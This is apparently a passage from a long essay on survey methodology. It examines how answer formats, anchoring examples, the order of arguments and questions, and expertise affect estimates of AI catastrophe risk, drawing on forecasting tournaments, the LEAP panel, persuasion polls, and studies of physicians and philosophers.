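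Follow-up work by the institute suggests that the examples influenced the answers. Karger says that when the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. This looks like anchoring, but he suggests that they may have chosen it only to say that the risk was very low. If that is right, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a considered estimate.

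Examples can also inform people, so a lower answer after seeing them is not necessarily more biased. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that someone in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but the method would work on a larger scale, because researchers know how often people die from stings and can check which format produces the most accurate estimates. Karger's colleagues had begun a large experiment of this kind by 2024. Karger acknowledges that it is difficult to apply findings about deaths with a known frequency to an event that has never happened.

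### Would experts show the same effect?

An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters have more practice with probability. The person who had raised the issue agreed that the effect would probably be smaller, but replied that it could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still be large. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, both close to the lifetime risk of dying from lightning.

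The tournament results give some support to the employee's view. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were evidently willing to write very small percentages when they thought an event was that unlikely. But we don't know whether they would have given the same figure as odds. They have also practised mostly on questions about less extreme probabilities. The research that made superforecasters famous used events that question writers judged 10% to 90% likely, because nobody can learn much from scoring forecasts of near-certainties. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published article on the tournament, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters can achieve only so much with rare or unprecedented events.

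People who know about AI are still subject to format effects. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers' timeline forecasts differed depending on whether the question fixed a year and asked for a probability, or fixed a probability and asked for a year. But that difference is a poor guide to how much asking for odds would change an expert's estimate of extinction risk, because dates are a different kind of answer from probabilities close to zero.

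Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. I therefore can't assume that the format has a large effect on their answers, or that it has none.

 

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. If the answer format affects experts as it affected the college graduates, the fivefold difference between the two scenarios is more reliable than either percentage.

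### Earlier forecasts as anchors

The tournament's organisers gave participants background documents on each risk, and the one on AI listed existing forecasts. A critic found seven: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The critic doubted that the experts' median was in the same region by coincidence, and suggested that they had been unwilling to give numbers far from the ones they had been shown. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate as the pessimists' position and did not want to go above it.

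Some participants relied on earlier forecasts. Karger recalls an expert who based an estimate on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. The expert was openly deferring to someone who had studied the subject, which is not necessarily anchoring.

The medians don't settle whether the list anchored participants' answers. In the first stage, when participants forecast privately, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6%, close to the 5% that appeared four times in the list. The superforecasters had access to the same list, and their median was 0.5%. By the end, the experts' median had fallen to 3%, away from the supposed anchor. The critic argues that superforecasters are better at resisting such biases. That could be true, but a theory that counts answers near 5% as evidence of anchoring and answers far from 5% as evidence of resistance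 is very hard to refute.

The experts may also have agreed with the earlier forecasters because both groups included many people from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If the earlier forecasts also came largely from people in the movement, we would expect similar numbers even if no expert had opened the background document.

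The organisers would have to randomise the document to establish an effect. One group could see the original list, another a list of equally genuine but lower forecasts, and a third the same arguments with no numbers. Comparing the private first forecasts people made before discussion spread the numbers between groups would show whether the list affected their answers. This would take many more people than the tournament's roughly 30 AI experts, whose answers ranged from below one in a thousand to near certainty.

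Even a clear difference between these groups might be due to sensible deference. To isolate anchoring, researchers could adapt Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, drawing a random percentage in front of each expert before asking for an estimate of the risk.

### A percentage of what?

A percentage is also hard to interpret if respondents and readers disagree about what it measures. This problem came up in November 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's monthly surveys track what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public believe about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to a summary of the institute's launch post.

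One question described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid one, AI could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compress years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

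In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts predicted the share of votes that each scenario would get. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but a share of votes is different from a probability. Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may well think the candidate has an 80% chance of winning.

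The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and a share *b* to choose it otherwise. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities:

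*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

With *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, an expert who believed that rapid progress had the 23% chance the institute reported (*p* = 23%) should have answered 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. With the same *a* and *b*, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, since (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) is about 0.04. The answer equals the probability for every *p* only if the expert expects the whole panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody to think it has happened when it hasn't.

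Few panellists probably did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. A footnote in the report described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, which is what the institute first reported, while others predicted the vote, but nobody can now tell how many did each.

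One of the report's authors, replying to Bouchard, initially defended presenting the answers as probabilities. The institute wanted a question it could score. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the panel's votes will be easy to count. Karger also told titotal that predicting the panel's view helps to separate it from the view of a stubborn individual who would choose "rapid" whatever happened. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now give the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18, but said that only a handful of the others dealt with AI progress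 in general.

Bouchard originally objected to the choice of scenarios. The slowest one already included substantial progress, so respondents who expected less had no scenario that matched their view, and the range might have pulled their expectations upwards. The report's author answered that "best matching" allowed people to choose the slow scenario even if they expected less progress than it described, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. Some panellists had said that the slow scenario had already been achieved, while Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 below 0.1%.

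As Bouchard noted, it is impossible to tell how much the scenarios influenced people from their answers to a single version of the question. The institute could add a fourth scenario with almost no progress after 2025 and show it to a random half of the panel. People who expect so little progress should already choose "slow" when there are three scenarios, so the new option should take answers only from "slow". If the figures for "moderate" and "rapid" were also lower in that half, the range of scenarios would be affecting the forecasts.

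The confusion between votes and probabilities is easier to fix. titotal suggests first asking experts how likely each scenario is, then how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice, and then what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The institute could score the answers about the panel in 2030, and until then readers would have the experts' own probabilities.

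## Does it matter which arguments people hear, and in what order?

Most people hear arguments about the risk of an AI catastrophe before they estimate it. One researcher might read an alarming book and then a sceptical reply, while a colleague reads the reply first. Once they have read both, they have the same information, so if they began with the same opinion and weigh evidence the same way, they should still agree. If they disagree only because of the order, it has biased at least one of them.

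Early information could influence the final judgement more than later information does (a primacy effect) or less (a recency effect). In a well-known example of primacy given in *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (2025), people tend to judge someone more favourably if they hear about the person's good traits before the bad ones.

### Why the last word might count for more

The belief-adjustment model of the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) is an influential theory of order effects. In this model, a person's current belief acts as an anchor, and each new piece of evidence moves it up or down. The size of the move depends partly on how strong the belief already is. A stronger belief falls further after negative evidence and rises less after positive evidence, which Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation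 Judgment*, call a contrast or surprise effect.

A simple version shows how this produces recency. Let *b* be someone's belief that AI will cause a catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the weight of an argument:

After an argument for: *b* + *w*(1 − *b*)

After an argument against: *b* − *wb*

Suppose the person starts at 0.50 and hears one argument on each side, both with a weight of 0.3.

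| Order | Start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.455 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.545 |

The argument against lowers a person's belief by 30% of its current value. This is a drop of 0.195 if the person is at 0.65 after hearing the argument for, but only 0.15 if they are still at 0.50. The argument for also has a larger effect when it comes last, so people who hear the same arguments in opposite orders end up 0.09 apart.

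If the argument in favour has weight *f* and the argument against has weight *a*, the gap between the two orders is *f* × *a*, wherever the person started. Strong arguments therefore produce larger order effects than weak ones. If both arguments point the same way, the model predicts no order effect. Two arguments for catastrophe, for example, shrink the distance between the belief and 1 by the same two factors in either order. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and a larger one when the conflicting pieces differed more in value.

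Someone who follows Bayes's rule, the standard rule of probability for revising beliefs, would show no gap. The rule is easiest to follow in odds:

Final odds = starting odds × *L*(for) × *L*(against)

Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the argument for the hypothesis doubles the odds and the argument against it halves them, a person who starts at 1:1 goes to either 2:1 or 1:2, then back to 1:1. The final probability is 0.50 either way because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. When arguments overlap, as they often do, the later one should count for less than it would alone, but a consistent Bayesian who allows for the overlap still reaches the same final belief in either order.

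The two accounts differ even more for someone who starts with a low estimate. A Bayesian who starts at 5% and hears the same pair of arguments ends back at 5%, while the simple adjustment model gives about 23% or 32%, depending on the order. One argument of each kind seems unlikely to move a researcher who had thought about the question for years that far. The weights would presumably be much smaller for such a person, and so would the order effect.

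### Doctors with the same facts

Some of the best evidence that professionals show recency comes from medicine. Bergus and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis*, gave physicians a written case of a woman who might have a urinary tract infection. One group read her medical history and the findings of a physical examination before the laboratory results, and another group read the laboratory results first. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) gives the average estimates of the 315 physicians at each step:

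| Order | After her complaint | After one set of findings | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination, then laboratory | 67% | 78% | 51% |
| Laboratory, then history and examination | 67% | 44% | 59% |

The final eight-point gap was statistically significant (*p* = .03). The simple adjustment model predicts a slightly larger gap of about 11 points. The history and examination raised the estimate a third of the way from 67% to 100%, and the laboratory results cut the estimate by about a third, so both weights were close to 0.33. Multiplying them gives the predicted gap.

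Medical findings are complicated, so the physicians might have interpreted the laboratory results differently once they knew the history. Coloured beads leave less room for interpretation. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (2022), participants watched beads come out of a hidden box and estimated the probability that it was each of two boxes. The researchers compared eight-bead sequences with their mirror images, so that most of the evidence for one box came either near the beginning or near the end. Participants gave that box a higher probability when the evidence came near the end.

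Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model also predicts recency when people revise their estimate after every piece of evidence, but primacy when they give a single estimate at the end. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, tested this with physicians who estimated the probability that a patient had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The physicians gave lower estimates when a history of lung cancer came at the end of the case rather than at the beginning. This recency effect appeared in both more and less experienced physicians. It also appeared both when they answered step by step and, contrary to the model, when they answered only once.

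This matters for AI because surveys usually ask for one estimate, after respondents have read any background material the organisers provide. The model predicts that the first argument would then have more influence, while the physicians' results suggest that the last one would. So even if we were sure that AI researchers show order effects, we couldn't tell from theory alone which way a particular document would shift their estimates.

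### Arguments with and without objections

Studies of arguments about AI risk have mostly varied which arguments people read rather than their order. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

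In the initial poll, each argument had counterarguments listed underneath. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept theirs the same, even though many called the argument fairly compelling. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this lopsided would occur only about one time in 80. The team then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. This upward shift is much less certain, because among 500 people the split is about 100 to 75, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 15.

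The objections gave people new information, but reversing two arguments adds none, so if answers change after a reversal, that is much better evidence of bias. We can't tell from the first poll whether order mattered, because the objections may have been stronger than the arguments or may simply have come last. AI Impacts could have tested this by placing the same objections above the argument in half of the questionnaires. One reader proposed following each counterargument with a reply, which would help readers but would change the content as well as the order.

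The main poll also included a control argument. The questionnaire introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Reassuringly, it was the third worst of the eleven at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Such ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether members of the public have followed an argument. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then reduced their estimate from 26% to zero.

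The least persuasive argument was that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on human extinction. A commenter suggested that participants had moved towards the 5%, which was well below their average starting estimate of 24%. This might be anchoring or deference to experts. In either case, an argument meant to show that the risk is serious could lower the estimates of people who already put it above 5%. But only about 45 people read each argument, so this argument's exact place in the ranking may be due to chance.

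The way participants entered their estimates also affected their answers. They typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. The team suspected that buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. It converted each range to a single number using something like the geometric mean, which for 5–25% is about 11%. The median estimate in the polls was also 11%, which may partly be a result of this conversion.

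The team called the project a small and scrappy poll without careful analysis or error checking, and warned that the answers were hard to make sense of without treating many of the changes as random noise. The project also compared results with and without counterarguments across separate rounds, not between randomly assigned groups. The polls are best read as a warning about method. In the main one, 35% of people changed their estimates after reading a short text, and a study that counted only increases would have made almost any argument look persuasive.

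### Longer essays and a live debate

A longer text might have a clearer effect. In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI posed a serious risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that average concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effect, but readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

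The placebo group makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Birth dates are also close to random with respect to people's views on AI. A commenter objected that readers could tell what Alexander wanted them to say and might have obliged him, particularly since they liked his blog and he had written one of the essays. Alexander had asked only half of the participants for their opinion beforehand, so that the others would have no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar results, which eases the concern about anchoring on an earlier answer but doesn't rule out politeness. Attrition is also a concern for the one-month result, because 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second.

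After reading the essays, people were slightly more inclined to think that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile, and that it would defeat humanity if it did. Alexander found little evidence that any one essay changed a particular belief more than the others did, even though the essays emphasised different steps in the argument. He suggested that people who became more worried overall may have raised their answers at every step, but thought the data were too noisy to be sure. If he was right, some readers absorbed a general impression of danger rather than the specific claims each essay defended.

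*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied the audience of a live discussion at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

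The 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, from the middle of one of the seven ranges people could choose to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer.

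Of those who changed their estimates, 29 went up and 6 went down, which is far too lopsided to be the kind of noise AI Impacts saw. But there was no control group, so nobody knows how much of the increase came from the arguments. Some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after an hour with a speaker who believed AI could kill everyone, although the survey was anonymous. A control group could have attended a talk of the same length on another subject and answered the same questions. A talk by a well-prepared sceptic would be an even better comparison, because it would show whether people move towards whatever case they have just heard.

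We also can't tell from the event whether order mattered. Kestin's counterarguments came after the talk, so a recency effect might have pulled estimates down, but Soares was there to answer them.

The increase was largest among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but acknowledge that two people are very weak evidence. A simpler explanation for the eight experts whose estimates did not change is that they had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. However, participants reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and those who had just learned a lot may have become more aware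 of how little they used to know. In the Slate Star Codex experiment, concern rose by 0.8 points among readers with little familiarity and 0.5 points overall, which Alexander did not think was much of a difference.

### What AI researchers are willing to read

None of these audiences was a sample of AI researchers. Vael Gates and Collin Burns recruited 28 AI researchers for a pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), choosing them at random from authors at three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was.

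The machine learning researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change as they grow, and their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the existential risk from AI systems that seek power. Many complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and appeals to fear, and wanted empirical evidence instead.

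Gates and Burns didn't measure whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed. As a commenter pointed out, an article unrelated to AI risk could have been rated highest, and Steinhardt spends little time on the risk in his posts. Researchers may have rated his posts highly because they found less in them to disagree with. We also can't infer a bias against philosophers from the ratings, since the eight pieces differed in their claims as well as in their authors and style. One could test for such a bias by showing researchers the same argument under either a philosopher's name or an engineer's.

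The study is still relevant to interpreting expert surveys. Much of the case for existential risk is philosophical, and researchers who dislike philosophical arguments probably don't finish many of them. Their estimates may therefore rest on only some of the arguments, as may the estimates of people who read a lot about AI takeovers.

### When the questions come in a different order

The order of questions can also change forecasts. In *The Prediction Order Effect*, Silverman and Barnea (2024) found that people choose improbable outcomes more often later in a series of predictions. Their six studies included 7,955 people recruited online or at university laboratories. In one study, 3,001 people predicted the winners of three basketball games in random order, knowing only the teams' rankings. The share who picked the lower-ranked team rose from 8.7% in the first prediction to 11.9% in the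 third.

The effect was much larger in a study of 178 students who guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar with 27 red balls and 23 black ones. If they saw this jar first, 5.6% guessed black, compared with 42.7% if they saw it after two jars that were more than 80% red. Silverman and Barnea think that people expect even a short series to include some surprises, so after predicting two likely outcomes they feel that a surprise is due. In another study, the effect shrank from about 28 percentage points to 17 when people first read why such draws are independent, which supports this explanation. Neither small payments for correct predictions nor a chance to revise them removed the effect.

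The main studies asked people to choose an outcome, whereas AI surveys mostly ask for probabilities or dates. When the researchers asked another group how likely a black ball was, the average answer was 45% if the jar came first and 47% if it came last, which was not a significant difference (*p* = .203). This experiment therefore gives little reason to expect respondents to a long AI survey to give higher probabilities to unlikely catastrophes near the end. The longest series in the studies also had only five predictions, and Silverman and Barnea note that professional forecasters may be less susceptible to the effect.

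AI milestones aren't independent. If machines can replace surgeons by 2040, they can probably replace many other workers by then. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) shows that a model based on Bayes's rule can produce order effects when respondents already believe that two questions are correlated. An earlier question may also remind respondents of something relevant, as AI Impacts' questions about single occupations may have done before its question about the full automation of labour. A gap caused by question order is therefore harder to classify as bias than one caused by the order of two arguments that everyone has read.

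### Reversing the arguments for AI researchers

There seems to be no published experiment in which AI researchers read the same arguments about risk in opposite orders. The order might affect their judgement, since physicians and even professional philosophers have shown order effects in their own fields. An experiment to test this would need two short texts, one arguing that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and one arguing that it is not, each understandable on its own. The organisers would randomly assign researchers to four groups.

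| Group | Reads first | Reads second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophe likely | Catastrophe unlikely |
| 2 | Catastrophe unlikely | Catastrophe likely |
| 3 | Catastrophe likely | Nothing |
| 4 | Catastrophe unlikely | Nothing |

Groups 1 and 2 would have the same information, so a difference between their average estimates would be an order effect. The effect of adding the sceptical text would be the difference between group 3 and the average of groups 1 and 2. Comparing group 3 with group 1 alone would repeat the problem in the AI Impacts polls, where the counterarguments always came last.

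Participants should know that a computer chose the order at random. Otherwise they might reasonably guess that the organisers had put the stronger case last, and treat the order as evidence. Half of each two-text group could give an estimate after each text, and the other half only at the end. This would test whether Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of primacy fails for AI researchers as it did for physicians.

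The sample would have to be fairly large because researchers disagree so much. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the standard deviation of their answers about extinction was roughly 25 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point order effect, or about 100 for a ten-point effect. A survey the size of the AI Impacts one could include groups this large.

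It would also be worth asking the same people again a month later, without showing them the texts. If the gap had disappeared, organisers would still need to vary the order of their background material, but there would be less reason to worry that researchers' long-held opinions depend on which book they read first.

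## Do expertise and reflection make people less susceptible?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested professional philosophers for order effects. Philosophers are a good test of whether expertise protects against such effects, because they train for years in careful argument and most of them know the same invented cases well.

The best-known example is the trolley problem. In one version, which I'll call Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the man.

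In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave cases like these to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, varying which case came first. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table shows the share of each group who rated the two actions the same.

| Group | Push first | Switch first | Gap |
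|---|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 68% | 53% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 71% | 55% | 16 points |
| Professional philosophers | 73% | 54% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

People who saw Push first tended to condemn it, and then judged flipping the switch about as harshly. Those who saw Switch first tended to accept it but still condemned pushing the man. This order effect was no smaller among philosophers. It looks larger among the 91 ethicists in the last row, but that could easily be due to chance. Philosophers also did no better on other kinds of question, such as whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree.

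After the cases, participants answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would explain why Push is worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), a blog post about the study, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first (*p* = .02). When the order of another pair of cases favoured the same conclusion, the figures were 70% and 28%. For ethicists with PhDs, they were 62% and 29%.

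By then everyone had read the same cases, so those who saw Switch first had no extra information. Schwitzgebel's explanation is that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and they then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not follow their verdicts in this way, possibly because they didn't see the connection. If he is right, skill in argument may make a biased judgement look better supported without making it less biased. An AI researcher with a vague impression of danger or safety could do something similar when asked to explain an estimate.

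### A slower test

The philosophers in the first study might have rushed, or had no firm opinion about trolleys. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to rule out both possibilities. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

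A random half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer. The researchers asked them to use the time to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

Everyone judged Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which a lever drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. On the scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The order moved the average verdict from slightly good to slightly bad, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations. Ratings of Push and Drop shifted by only 0.18 and 0.31 standard deviations.

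Reflection changed some verdicts. Among those told to reflect, 39% rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But reflection did not detectably reduce the order effect, for philosophers or anyone else.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that order effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the subject. This held for the 77% who were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who said they had already formed a stable opinion about them, and the 20% who claimed expertise. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated both cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among all other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The ethicists' larger shift might be due to chance (*p* = .06), especially since it was one of eleven such comparisons.

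Philosophical training may still make some difference on these cases. Among ethicists and other philosophers combined, the figure rose from about 39% to 53%. The totals for the whole sample imply that the rise among non-philosophers was from roughly 33% to 60%, nearly twice as large. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (*p* = .08), and a real benefit of expertise should have been greatest among the ethicists, who showed the opposite. But the study was only large enough to reliably detect near-immunity, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for philosophers.

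They showed no sign of one on the other test, a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. An outbreak is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by the number of people who would die, so programme A meant 600 deaths.

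| Group | Chose the gamble when the options counted deaths | Chose the gamble when they counted lives saved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Non-philosophers | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

These figures are for the first problem of this kind that each person saw, and some people read about a nuclear accident instead of a disease. The researchers kept the problems close to the famous original to make it easy for experts to recognise. Philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects still showed effects of about the same size.

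One objection is that the two descriptions differ slightly in meaning. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" could mean that at least 600 will die. On that reading, it is sensible to prefer programme A in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second problem just as much, but those answers had moved towards an even split. They also think experts would have known the numbers were meant to be exact.

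The new study did not replicate one of the main results from 2012. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, not a significant difference. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original and had not heard of the earlier research, so this is a weak test of whether the first result was a fluke. Still, the evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on particular cases is now much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

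### The expertise defence

These experiments matter to philosophy because philosophers often test theories against their intuitions about invented cases. When psychologists and experimental philosophers showed that ordinary people's intuitions vary with irrelevant details, some philosophers replied that this is little evidence about professionals' intuitions, just as the public's poor intuitions about infinity are no reason to distrust mathematicians. Philosophers call this reply the expertise defence.

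Rini distinguishes two forms of the expertise defence in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. Philosophers might have better intuitions than other people, or they might have equally poor intuitions but use them more carefully, discarding any that seem fleeting or uncertain. The order effect on verdicts counts against the claim that philosophers have better intuitions. The evidence against the claim that they use their intuitions more carefully came from the effect on principles, so the failure to replicate that effect weakens the case against the second form.

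Rini also finds it odd that order affected the philosophers, since they had met these cases many times and could have repeated their usual answers. Perhaps those who changed their answers had never settled on one, or knew that their reactions were unstable. Such philosophers would be unlikely to base a theory on those reactions, and they may be a minority. Rini infers from the figures for the doctrine of double effect that order affected about 42% of philosophers. However, a gap of 42 points means that order affected at least 42%, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out.

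The 2015 study provides evidence against part of this argument, since philosophers who reported a stable opinion shifted as much as the rest. Rini has replied that people may be reluctant to admit that their professional opinions are unstable, so the question may not have identified the philosophers whose opinions were in fact stable.

Later experiments suggest that expertise may help with some biases and not others. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a preregistered study in which ethicists and laypeople judged five moral scenarios, each designed to produce a different effect. In one, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants read either that the noise would result in the swimmers "being saved" or that it would result in the fisherman "being killed", and said whether the man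 should make the noise. Which ending they read significantly affected laypeople's answers but not ethicists'.

This doesn't show that ethicists are less susceptible, because a significant effect in one group and not the other doesn't establish a difference between the groups. Across all five scenarios, the average effect was smaller for ethicists, but again the difference was not significant. One of the researchers also acknowledged that the result for laypeople in the shark case would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A scenario modelled on the disease problem had the strongest effect, and it influenced both groups.

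Another scenario tested whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported this bias in both philosophers and non-philosophers, though in opposite directions. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect in either group, and suspect that the bias doesn't exist. The lack of an effect among philosophers is therefore not evidence that expertise protected them, but a reminder that some published biases aren't real.

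### Professionals who give numbers

Moral verdicts are very different from estimates of risk. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack studied a more similar task by asking legal professionals in Germany to sentence a shoplifter in a fictional case. The participants first threw a pair of dice, which the researchers had secretly loaded to total either 3 or 9, and considered whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months. Those who threw a 9 gave sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who threw a 3, and experience did not reduce the effect.

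This is clear evidence of anchoring, since the participants, like those who watched the wheel of fortune, believed that the number was random. But sentencing a fictional shoplifter has no correct answer, whereas an AI catastrophe either will or won't happen. Estimating the chance of an illness, as the physicians did, is more like forecasting AI risk, and the experienced physicians were no less prone to recency than the others.

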